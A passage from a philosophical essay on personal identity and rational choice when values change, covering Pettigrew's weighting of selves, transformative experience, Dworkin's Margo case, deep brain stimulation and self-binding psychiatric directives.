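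Mara's conduct is less decisive evidence against her sentence than it looked. Miller distinguishes the attitudes people have towards their own pasts and futures from those they use to keep track of others. Mara treated her father as the same man because his character had lasted, but she might still care most about memory in her own case. If so, her treatment of her father doesn't conflict with her sentence, and the only evidence against it is her years of work for causes that will outlast her.

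### Two criteria for one successor

The two kinds of attitude can conflict when people disagree about what counts as survival for someone they both care about. In Miller's example, Mary's concern for her own future follows psychological continuity, and she is happy to use a teletransporter. Her husband, Jeremy, cares about physical continuity both for himself and for her. He begs her not to go because he believes the machine would kill her and a stranger would come home in her place.

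If only Mary's attitudes settle what she survives, Jeremy is wrong, and he ought to stop worrying once he understands her attitudes. Miller thinks this ignores how much Mary's survival matters to Jeremy. If the whole community's attitudes settle it, Jeremy has a tiny influence on the result, but so does Mary, which seems worse. They could each be using "survive" in a different sense, but then they wouldn't really be disagreeing. A friend who thought survival required both physical and psychological continuity would need a third sense.

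Miller therefore suggests that "Mary will survive" is true or false only relative to whoever is judging it. It is true for Mary and false for Jeremy, as "Vegemite is tasty" can be true for one person and false for another. This explains why they keep arguing although they agree about all the facts. The view also helps with infants, who don't yet have settled attitudes about their own futures. If one treatment would preserve a baby's psychology and another only its body, parents who care about psychological continuity have a reason to choose the first. On a theory that consults only the baby's attitudes, there might be no fact about which treatment the baby would survive.

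This doesn't settle what Jeremy should do if Mary is in a coma and he has to decide about a procedure that she would survive by his criterion but not by hers. Miller suggests that he might follow hers because he is acting in her place, much as someone making lunch for a guest should go by the guest's tastes. But Miller also says that Jeremy could give his own view some weight and that such decisions are difficult. This one is difficult in a way the lunch comparison leaves out, because Jeremy would have to live with the result. He might be grieving for his wife while someone who looked exactly like her sat across the table.

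### When the change rewrites the criterion

A change can also create this disagreement within a single life. Suppose Mara's concern for herself does follow memory, and the operation that produces M1 alters what that concern follows, along with her other values. M1 remembers Mara's life but identifies only with people who share her new values. M1 is Mara by Mara's criterion, but M1's own criterion makes Mara somebody else whose memories she has. Conversely, if M2's concern followed values, she would recognise herself in Mara, although Mara would not have recognised herself in M2.

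Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept such results. On their view, each stage of a life has its own criterion, and the same-person relation can hold from Mara's point of view but not from M1's. Numerical identity can't be one-sided like this, which is another reason they think the relation is something else. They are willing to say that several persons can share some or all of their stages, since each person is a set of stages seen from one stage's point of view. If people's concerns change little over their lives, these persons will largely coincide.

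Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also consider letting each stage decide only which stage comes next. A woman who changed her criterion a little with every modification could then survive a long series of them, as long as each stage accepted the one after it. But the first stage might not regard the last as herself at all, just as the original Gandhi would not have approved of the murderer. They therefore prefer to let each stage's own attitudes decide what counts as survival for that stage. They make an exception for someone who wants to defer to her later selves. If Mara cares that there is someone her next self would accept, then someone that person would accept, and so on, the chain counts as her survival because she cares about it.

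Nozick's theory faces the same difficulty, because people can set new weights. Barrette calls a complete break with the old weights a "self-revolution", and imagines a Jewish man under Nazi rule who can't lie convincingly and can save his family only by really becoming a Nazi. He succeeds, and no longer identifies with his family or his religion. If he is allowed to use his new weights to judge whether he is still the same man, he may be able to pass almost any test he likes. Barrette finds Nozick's position ambiguous, but thinks it seems to imply that identity survives every self-revolution.

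Barrette proposes that a revolution preserves a person to the extent that it is valuable. When Saul, who had persecuted Christians, became an apostle, his past gave his new life much of its meaning, and Barrette thinks the same of Malcolm X's early years as a petty criminal. By this standard, the man who became a Nazi has no claim to have survived the change. The proposal is morally attractive, but people can become much worse and still be the same people. The man's wife would have good reason to say that her own husband had turned against her.

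*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) examines the problem in AI systems that could rewrite the tests that determine whether they count as the same system. In Perrier's algebra, an operation U changes the system, and another operation, Π, picks out the part that must last for it to remain the same system. If UΠ = ΠU, applying the change and the test in either order gives the same result, and the change preserves the test's division between that part and the rest.

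For example, let the numbers *m* and *v* stand for a system's memories and values, and let the test keep *v* and set *m* to zero. A change that doubles *m* and leaves *v* alone gives (0, *v*) whether it comes before or after the test. But if a change adds *m* to *v*, the order matters. Making the change first gives (0, *v* + *m*), while applying the test first leaves no *m* to add and gives (0, *v*). The results differ because the change mixes the memories into the values, which were supposed to stay fixed.

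Perrier proves that changing the distinctions from which a system builds its picture of itself generally changes the picture too, unless the effects cancel out. Perrier concludes that a system that can rewrite its own test of sameness has an identity only relative to whatever someone chooses to hold fixed. The algebra can't show which test is right, because whoever uses it has to choose Π first. But it does show why asking M1 won't settle whether Mara survived. The operation could have made M1 certain that she was Mara, just as a surgeon could have made Idris delighted with his new character.

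Perrier observes that ordinary software avoids the problem because engineers track versions outside the program. Mara did something similar when she wrote her sentence down. The operation can't change what she wrote, but M1 may see no reason to accept it.

### How people judge in practice

If a community's practice helps to settle who survives, we need to know what the practice is. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on how ordinary people make these judgements. For example, Blok, Newman and Rips asked participants to imagine that doctors had moved the brain of a man called Jim into a new body and destroyed his old body. Participants agreed that the patient was still Jim if his memories had survived the operation, and disagreed if they had not. Mara's rule about memory therefore has some support in common opinion.

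But other studies support the view that Mara's conduct suggested. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how much changes to various traits would affect whether someone was still the same person. Changes to moral traits had the largest effect, larger than changes to memory. They then studied the families of patients with three diseases: frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral character; Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory; and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which damages control of movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to see the patient as a different person, and moral changes did the most harm to relatives' relationships with the patient.

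Kevin Tobia found that people's judgments about whether someone is still the same person depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. His work, discussed in Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, used stories based on Phineas Gage, a railway foreman known for the change in his character after a brain injury. People were more inclined to think that Gage was still the same man if he had changed for the better than if he had changed for the worse. This finding resembles Barrette's proposal, but it doesn't show that people's judgments are right.

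Tobia's two versions may also have differed in how large a change they described. In a comment on the symposium, Vilius Dranseika suggested that people expect character to improve with time, so a decline may strike them as a bigger change. In his small pilot study, participants rated the size of each change from 1 to 7, but both versions scored so close to the top that he couldn't detect any difference. Tobia partly agreed. Nobody doubts that a toddler who speaks in two-word sentences is still the same person after growing into an eloquent adult, but people might be less sure if the eloquent adult slowly came to speak like a toddler.

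A more serious problem for all these studies is that "not the same person" can mean "very different". Earp and colleagues also describe an experiment on drug addiction, in which participants in the United States rated a fictional person who had become addicted as closer to "a completely different person" than to "completely the same person". A scale with intermediate points is suited to measuring resemblance, and participants could have answered this way without believing that anyone had ceased to exist. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could take intermediate answers as evidence that people think survival comes in degrees, but the answers would fit equally well if participants were only rating how much the person's character had changed.

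Conventionalists should therefore pay more attention to what communities do than to what people say on questionnaires. A wife may say that dementia has turned her husband into a different man, but she is still married to him, and no official will issue a death certificate for a change of character. In law and everyday dealings, people mostly treat the same living body as the same person, even when they emphasise morality or memory in talking about identity. This practice developed in a world without teletransporters or uploads, so it gives little guidance about M3. The questionnaire studies are also limited, since most participants came from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

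Even so, judgements about identity can affect how people treat one another. The introduction to the symposium on Tobia's paper gives the example of governments that chemically castrate sex offenders without their consent. People who think an improvement leaves identity intact may be too willing to let the state make such changes. If the whole community agreed that the altered offender was the same man, a conventionalist would struggle to object on grounds of identity, but a conativist could at least ask what he had cared about keeping.

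## How can you choose a change that will alter what you value?

Even if Mara were certain that M1 would be her, she would still have to decide whether to become M1. People normally decide by consulting their values, but this operation would change hers. M1's life might look empty to Mara now but excellent to M1 later. Bricker faced the same difficulty in *Prudence* when he tried to define a prudent life by the person's own idea of the good, because her ideas at different times may conflict radically.

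### Too many sets of values

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. A person's utilities are numbers that measure how much she values each possible outcome, and her credences measure how confident she is that an option would lead to it. To evaluate an option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence in it and adds up the results:

V(a) = Σ P(s, given a) × U(a and s)

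Here *a* is the option and *s* ranges over the ways the world might turn out. She should choose an option with the highest V. The formula works for almost any set of values, but it can use only one.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation would suit her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects that police work would make her value conformity much more.

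| Whose values | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri as a police officer | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri as a conservation officer | 3 | 5 |

Whichever job she takes, she will later think she chose correctly. She already knows what each job would do to her, so her credences can't settle which row she should use.

Some apparent changes of value are easier to deal with. If you prefer lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, you should order chocolate for Friday, even on a Monday, because you value enjoying your food on both days and only the flavour you enjoy changes. Pettigrew objects to treating Aneri's case the same way, by supposing that she always values getting whatever she prefers at the time. She would then have to join the police, and anyone else would have to accept any change of values, however drastic, that left them better satisfied. Pettigrew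 thinks this pays too little attention to what people value now.

Aneri could also ask which values she would like to have. This can help someone who is too serious and wishes he cared more for fun. But if Aneri became a police officer who valued conformity, she might also be glad that she valued it, and then her wishes about her values would have changed along with the values.

### Not knowing what it will be like

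The American philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) added a second difficulty, using the example of a choice to become a vampire. A friend who has become one explains that you can't know what it is like until you are one, so you have to decide whether to rely on testimony for an irreversible choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and personally transformative if it changes things such as your core preferences and goals. A first taste of Vegemite is probably only epistemically transformative. Paul's main example of both is becoming a parent. In Aneri's table, an epistemic transformation leaves a number blank, and a personal transformation adds a row.

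Some philosophers think you may be able to estimate the value of a transformative experience before you have it. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to care for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could imagine being a parent by building on experience of babysitting. Paul replied to Harman that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. This reply preserves the definition of a transformative experience, but it means that fewer actual choices fit it.

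Others accept that you can't know beforehand what an experience is like but deny that you need to know this to choose rationally. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems rational to look.

Pettigrew, who spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, treats his future utility as another uncertainty. Suppose 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12, and he has no reason to think he is unusual. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8. If he values staying childless at 0, he should not adopt.

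Paul objects that a person who chose this way would let statistics about other people decide how he lives, and that the choice would not be authentically his own. But he consults the statistics because they are evidence about his own reactions, and it is hard to see why evidence should make a choice less authentic. Sarah Moss makes the stronger objection that he may not know whether the statistics apply to him. In an example based on her work, half of the people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is a half. Someone considering a new kind of self-modification would know even less, because there would be no earlier patients to ask.

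### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own advice, quoted in The Marginalian (2017), is to choose big life changes by whether we want to discover who we'll become. A prospective parent can't know how much she would enjoy parenthood, but she can already tell whether she wants to find out. Paul calls this choosing for revelation.

Pettigrew replies that the new question has the same outcomes as the old one. You can't discover the taste of durian, a fruit people tend to love or hate, without eating some. The proposal therefore helps only if you ignore everything about the outcome except its novelty, and you could just as well ignore everything except its moral value. If you care whether you will enjoy being a parent, leaving that out of the decision doesn't make you any less uncertain about it.

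The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other objections. One is that having a child out of curiosity shows too little concern for the child. Paul might answer that this objection is moral and applies equally to having a child out of self-interest. The other, from Agnes Callard, is that the proposal gives no way to rank discoveries. A woman choosing between a convent and a family would find out who she becomes either way. Curiosity is also a poor guide when the successor might be terrible. Gandhi could be very curious about the murderer he would become after a hundred pills, but that would hardly be a reason to take them.

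Callard's aspirants already have a reason beyond curiosity for what they are doing, even if they don't fully grasp it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a view on which someone could rationally and authentically choose to become a parent in this way. This kind of reason suits people who change gradually, as Nora did. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommends easing into big decisions, for example by living with someone before marrying them. That is good advice as long as the person can still turn back and would still want to. After fifty pills, Gandhi could stop, but he would no longer see much reason to.

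### Bykvist on prudence

In *Prudence for changing selves*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006) imagines that you know you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. You can't simply do what your future self would prefer, because whichever option you choose, you will prefer the other.

Bykvist argues that what you prudentially ought to do depends on how you would feel about each life while leading it, not on how you would feel about a life you never led. Suppose that if you marry, you will rate your married life at 7 and the single life you missed at 8. If you stay single, you will rate your single life at 4 and the marriage you missed at 9. Only the 7 and the 4 are ratings of a life you would be leading, so you should marry, although you will sometimes wish you hadn't.

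This is a sensible way to deal with regret, but it concerns only prudence, or what is good for the person choosing. Even if the last Gandhi were delighted with his life, there would still be overwhelming moral reasons against becoming him. Prudence also has its own puzzle about what makes one life better than another. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if we say that our preferences determine what is better for us and our desires determine what is good for us. Suppose that, if married, you would want to be married but want even more to be single, and that, if single, you would hate being single. Your desires in each life would make marriage good for you and single life bad. But the preferences you would have if married would make single life better for you than marriage, and something bad can't be better than something good.

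### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew wants the chooser's present values to count as well. He suggests that you treat yourself as a group of past, present and future selves who have to reach a joint decision. For each way your life might go, you take a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that life assign to it. You then use these averages and your present credences in the usual formula. He sees no need to average credences, because rational present credences already reflect what you know about your beliefs at other times.

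If Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, becoming a police officer scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Even if she gives her present self twice as much weight as her future self, she should still join.

Mara's choice could be less favourable to change. Suppose that staying as she is scores 6 by every self's values, and that becoming M1 scores 2 by Mara's present values and 9 by M1's. If Mara's weight is *w* and M1's is 1 − *w*, changing scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*, which is more than 6 only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

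| Mara's weight | M1's weight | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 0.43 | 0.57 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 6 | 3.8 |

Changing loses even if the two selves count equally, and wins only if M1 has more than four-thirds of Mara's weight. In the last row, Mara weights her successors by psychological connectedness, and M1 keeps only 35 per cent of the direct links, as the woman did after ten modifications. M1 then gets a weight of 0.35 against Mara's 1, and changing scores (2 + 0.35 × 9) ÷ 1.35, or about 3.8. No successor is more connected to Mara than she is to herself, so weights based on connectedness alone could never favour this change.

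### Can two selves use the same scale?

These calculations assume that a 9 from M1 means the same as a 9 from Mara. But utilities are like temperatures in that we can change the scale without changing the facts. If we double all of M1's utilities and subtract 6, she still rates staying at 6, but she now rates changing at 12 instead of 9. Her preferences are the same, even between gambles, but changing is now the better choice whenever Mara's weight is below 0.6, rather than 0.43. Unless something ties the two scales together, the threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

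One way to compare different selves' utilities is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew points out that a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would then assign more and more utility to a lemon ice cream, just because his worst outcome had got worse. Another way is to ask Mara to imagine being M1 and compare the two lives from the inside, but if Paul is right about transformative experiences, she can't do that.

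Pettigrew solves this by comparing intervals. As a police officer, Aneri might judge that her rating of a life in the police with chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between that life and the same life with vanilla. Two suitable comparisons of this kind are enough to put both selves' values on one scale.

This is easier for people than measuring the absolute strength of their desires, but they still have to remember how strongly they used to feel. M1 might be able to, but M2 probably couldn't, because she would lose most of her personal memories. Mara also needs the answer before the operation, when neither successor exists to give it.

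### Does a merely possible successor get a say?

M1 will exist only if Mara creates her. Under Pettigrew's rule, M1's values count towards the life in which she exists but not towards the life in which Mara stays the same. This makes no difference if M1 would also rate staying at 6. But suppose M1 would pity Mara's old life and rate staying at 1. If that rating counted, staying would score 6*w* + (1 − *w*), and changing would win whenever *w* was below two-thirds. Leaving the rating out seems right because, if Mara stays as she is, M1 will never exist to pity her. Bykvist gives much the same reason.

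It is harder to decide how much M1's enthusiasm for her own life should count in its favour. Suppose the surgeon offers to make M1 so easily pleased that she rates her life at 20. Even if Mara keeps 70 per cent of the weight, changing now scores (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 20) = 7.4, so by the rule she should go ahead. The surgeon could make almost any change look worthwhile in this way, just as Idris's surgeon could have made him delighted with the character he was given. The rule lets the weights differ between possible lives, so Mara could give less weight to a successor whose satisfaction came with the operation, but she would need a reason from outside the formula to do so.

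If M1 would not be Mara in the sense that matters to her, M1's happiness may also be no benefit to Mara. Rebecca Chan makes this point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is worth trying to believe in God for the chance of eternal happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in this sense, the happiness would not be his. Mara could still want M1 to be happy, but her reason would be more like a reason to help another person.

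### What should fix the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few constraints on the weights. He denies that we must weight all our selves equally, because that could leave some people alienated from their own decisions. He also denies that past selves must count for nothing, though Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly by what you wanted ten years ago, and many people would agree. Suppose an earlier self went without holidays for years to pay for a boat, and you have since lost interest in sailing. Pettigrew suggests that a past self's sacrifice can be a reason to give its values some weight if you now benefit from it.

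These suggestions help people think about their choices, but they don't supply the weights. The present Mara has to choose those, and she can usually get the answer she wants by choosing them carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the method treats our future selves like third parties rather than as integrated parts of ourselves. It is odd to negotiate with the person I am about to become as if I were deciding how much to do for my neighbour.

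### Counting only present values

Someone could reply that Mara doesn't need weights, because her present values already include whatever concern she has for her successors, and she should act on those. If her score of 2 for becoming M1 already reflects M1's happiness, adding M1's 9 counts that happiness twice. Pettigrew responds by distinguishing what a self values at a given time from the utilities it should use to make decisions. This avoids the double counting as long as Mara leaves her concern for M1 out of the 2. But if she may then give M1 any weight she likes, including none, using weights will often lead to the same choice as acting on her present values.

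The view that only present values count fits well with time-slice rationality. Brian Hedden, who defends it in *Time-slice rationality*, claims that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between two stages of one person is not importantly different from the relation between stages of two people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes two parts of the view, that all requirements of rationality concern how a person is at a single time, and that your beliefs about your attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden is partly responding to puzzle cases about identity. For example, a man who steps out of a teletransporter can reason about what to do next without first working out whether he is the traveller who stepped in.

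On this account, M1 is like another person to Mara. It doesn't follow that Mara should ignore M1, because people can care a great deal about others. To conclude that only present values count, we must also assume that what Mara ought to do depends on what she cares about now. If so, she should stay as she is, since by her present values staying scores 6 and changing scores 2.

The usual worry about time-slice rationality is that worthwhile projects take time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stick with it. A student who sincerely changed her mind every week might have sensible reasons each time but never graduate. Hedden can reply that this is unfortunate but not irrational, and that a student who wants a degree has reason now to avoid such changes. This reply is plausible for someone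 whose interests really do change, but less convincing for someone like Nora, who spent twelve years working towards values she only partly understood, because what she did in any one year makes little sense without the other years.

A view based on present values can also treat future values as evidence. *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015), a chapter of Hedden's book, discusses the idea that desires are a kind of belief. If they are beliefs about what is good, a successor who disagrees with you may know something you don't. Parents who say they came to value their children more than their free time may have learned what children are worth, and a prospective parent has some reason to trust them. A patient would learn nothing if a surgeon installed the same opinion. So before Aneri gives any weight to the police officer's 10, she should try to find out whether she would learn something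 good about conformity from police work, or would just get used to it.

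## When earlier and later selves disagree, whom should others obey?

Pettigrew designed his weights for people deciding about their own lives. Often someone else, such as a spouse, a doctor or a court, has to decide between two conflicting instructions from the same person.

### A promise to a younger husband

In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he may say later, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Suppose that in middle age he begs her to consent.

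Parfit thought the wife could plausibly refuse her husband's request. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But she made this promise to the young man she married, and she may feel that her middle-aged husband can't release her on the young man's behalf. The young man also foresaw this request and wanted the promise as a defence against it, so the promise would be useless if she gave way as soon as he asked.

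The older man has a case too, because he is of sound mind, remembers why he wanted to give the land away, and now disagrees. We usually let competent adults change their minds, and at fifty he may know things about land and officials that he didn't know at twenty-five. The young man discounts the older man's objections by claiming that the older man is somebody else, but this also undermines the pledge, because it would mean the young man was trying to give away somebody else's land.

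Parfit could answer that an "earlier self" is only a part of one man's life, and that the wife can have obligations to both parts. This removes the contradiction, but then she can't decide what to do from the weak links between them. She would do better to ask why he changed his mind. If he has simply grown fond of being rich, he has become what the young man feared, and she has good reason to keep her promise. If he has discovered that a corrupt governor would seize the land before the peasants got it, his younger self would probably have wanted her to give way.

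### Margo's directive

The older nobleman can explain why he disagrees with his younger self, but many people with dementia can't. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student used to visit. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she enjoyed painting and peanut butter sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

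Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. His first argument concerns Margo's interests. According to Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in things that make a life genuinely better, such as achievement, close relationships and living up to worthy ideals. Margo once had a view about what kind of life, and what kind of ending, would be good for her. Dworkin held that when someone can no longer see her life as a whole, other people should go by the view she had when she could.

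Dworkin's second argument relies on what he called precedent autonomy, the idea that a competent decision keeps its authority when the person can no longer make a new one. He thought the right to autonomy protects people's capacity to live by their own convictions. Margo has lost that capacity, so her present wishes don't overturn her earlier decision. This argument doesn't help the young nobleman, because his older self still has convictions and can act on them.

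The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the patient's present interests. In her view, those interests depend on what an incompetent patient is still capable of, and dignity and privacy don't affect the well-being of someone too impaired to care about them. If doctors followed Margo's earlier wishes, she would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of convictions she no longer has. Dresser also argued that people who write directives may know little about what living with dementia is like, and that they can't reconsider once they find out.

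The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted Dworkin's idea that past values take over when someone loses a certain capacity, but thought the capacity he chose was too demanding. In a 1999 article she argued that a person still values something if she can give some account of why it is good and has some sense that she could be wrong about it, even if she has no view of her life as a whole. Many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this, and Jaworska thought we should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. She later lowered the threshold to caring, which requires a strong and lasting emotional attachment but no judgement about what is good. On Jaworska's view, Margo's present outlook prevails if she cares about her painting in this way, but her older values prevail if she only enjoys each sandwich as it comes.

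Franklin-Hall objects that if people's past values are relevant to their good, it is unclear why both thresholds count those values for nothing until a person loses a capacity, and then for everything. He proposes considering each value separately. If someone still understands what she used to value and why, but no longer values it, she has revised her view and the old value no longer counts. If she can no longer understand it, she hasn't revised her view, and the old value still has some bearing on what is good for her, even while she cares about simpler things.

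He applies this to less drastic cases than Margo's. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's and lives contentedly in a care home, walks around half undressed and doesn't mind, though propriety and privacy used to be part of his idea of a dignified life. Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, happily gives away heirlooms that she used to want to keep in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. On Franklin-Hall's view, much depends on whether she jokes because she has decided that heirlooms are silly or because she can't follow what her daughter is saying.

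This test seems better than a single threshold, and it explains why the older nobleman and Margo differ. It is less helpful with Mara's successor M1. M1 would remember Mara's values and could explain them, so by this test she would have revised them, even though an operation changed them.

The harm to the present patient also matters. Staff can close Mr Amato's door and help him dress without taking away anything he enjoys, so they have little reason not to respect what he used to care about. Following Margo's directive would take away everything she still has. Someone could accept that past values always count and still think they are too weak to justify letting a happy woman die of a treatable illness.

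### Is the patient somebody else?

Dresser and others raised a more basic problem for advance directives. If dementia destroys enough of a person's memory and character, the patient may no longer be the person who signed. The directive would then have no more authority over the patient's medical care than a stranger's instructions.

Anyone who thinks that people are organisms can deny this, because the same organism signed the form and now lies in the bed. A defender of a psychological criterion can deny it too, by setting the threshold for survival low enough that a few remaining memories and traits are sufficient. If a patient falls below even that threshold, it may be doubtful whether she is still a person. People who say that the patient is somebody new would also have to explain why she still has Margo's pension and is still the mother of Margo's children. Franklin-Hall adds that many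 patients lose a particular value but keep so much else that nobody could reasonably doubt who they are, so the puzzle about former values would remain in any case.

Under these answers, the directive is not a stranger's, but it still lacks some of its authority. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why people value making their own choices. The first reason is instrumental, since people usually know best what they will like. The second is representative, since a choice can express a person's tastes and values, as when a man picks a present for his wife. The third is symbolic, since denying an adult choices that other adults make treats her as less than a full member of society. White argues that when a person has few psychological links to her later self, the first two reasons weaken, even if she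 will undoubtedly be the same organism, but the symbolic reason remains. Someone whose tastes will be quite different can't rely on her present ones to predict what will suit her, and she may come to reject what her choice expressed.

In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Wilkinson (2023) suggests a compromise for dementia in which doctors could treat the earlier self's directive like the views of a close relative. They would normally follow it but could override it to prevent clear harm, for example if it refused pain relief. This gives the directive less authority than Dworkin wanted. It would suit someone who wrote a directive mainly to guide her doctors, but not someone who wrote it because she didn't trust them.

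### A patient with two settings

Doctors can't briefly restore the judgement of a person with advanced dementia to ask what she thinks, but in one Dutch case they could restore a patient's judgement by adjusting a device. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a man of 62 who had been receiving deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease for three years. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

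The patient seemed to have only two options left: living in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move around and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, his doctors considered him competent to decide about his own treatment while off stimulation. In that condition he chose the psychiatric ward and entered it under a legal committal order, as he wished.

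The patient himself decided, and his decision counted because he was competent when he made it. Relying on his competence doesn't require anyone to say which condition showed the real man. Kraemer has suggested that the patient may have felt authentic with the stimulation on and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it depends on her interpretation of the case, not on anything the patient reported. Wanting to get out of bed would explain his choice just as well.

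In a later article, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) accept that changes like his leave numerical identity intact. They think the ethically important question is whether patients experience the changes as disruptive or liberating. That question is reasonable for many patients, but mania could make this man feel liberated, just as a surgeon could have made Idris delighted, so the man's competent choice is a better guide.

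Competence can't determine which choice to follow when a patient is competent both times but chooses differently. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, illustrate this with a fictional patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that might remove it. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she thinks the harder operation is too risky. She feels more confident about it at a second consultation, with the stimulator off. She understands the options and can weigh them at both consultations.

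Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that she normally keeps the stimulator on.

| What the doctors follow or do | Result for Ruth | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice in her usual condition | simple operation | her settings may change after the operation |
| Her latest choice | harder operation | she may have spent little time in that condition |
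| Her earliest choice | simple operation | she has had the least time to think |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other condition | depends on her response | she has to judge them with the device either on or off |
| Redesign the treatments until both choices agree | a new plan, if surgeons can find one | she may have little left to choose between |

English law already favours Ruth's latest choice, because an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has capacity. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should offer to ask patients with implants twice. A competent patient may decline to have the device switched off and still keep her right to choose. They don't recommend one of the five approaches over the others, since that would require a theory of what makes a preference authentic, and an implant can become part of who someone is. Showing Ruth her own earlier reasons seems the most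 promising approach, because she might discover that her objection to the harder operation came mostly from low mood, but it would take a lot of her doctors' time.

### Tying yourself to the mast

While competent, the Parkinson's patient agreed to a confinement that would continue after he lost competence. Psychiatric patients can make a similar arrangement, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, for a crisis that may never come. The patient consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and tells staff to ignore her if she refuses it during the crisis. The name "Ulysses contract" refers to the story in which Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

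People have promoted self-binding directives since the 1970s, mainly for conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which someone may seriously damage her own life during an episode and refuse help she would want at other times. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes two differences from ordinary psychiatric directives. A patient can write an ordinary directive alone, whereas a representative of the treatment team also signs a self-binding one. The patient also can't revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

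The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law explicitly provides for self-binding directives, and has done so since 2008. German law makes advance directives binding, including in psychiatry, but doesn't explicitly provide for self-binding ones. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch law also makes ordinary advance refusals binding, but that doctors can override a patient's refusal if she has a mental health condition, poses a serious risk to herself or others, and meets the other criteria for involuntary treatment. An earlier self in the Netherlands can therefore authorise compulsory treatment more reliably than she can prevent it.

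According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, very few people have completed a directive under the Dutch law, and staff rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. There is therefore little experience of how well these directives work when a patient resists.

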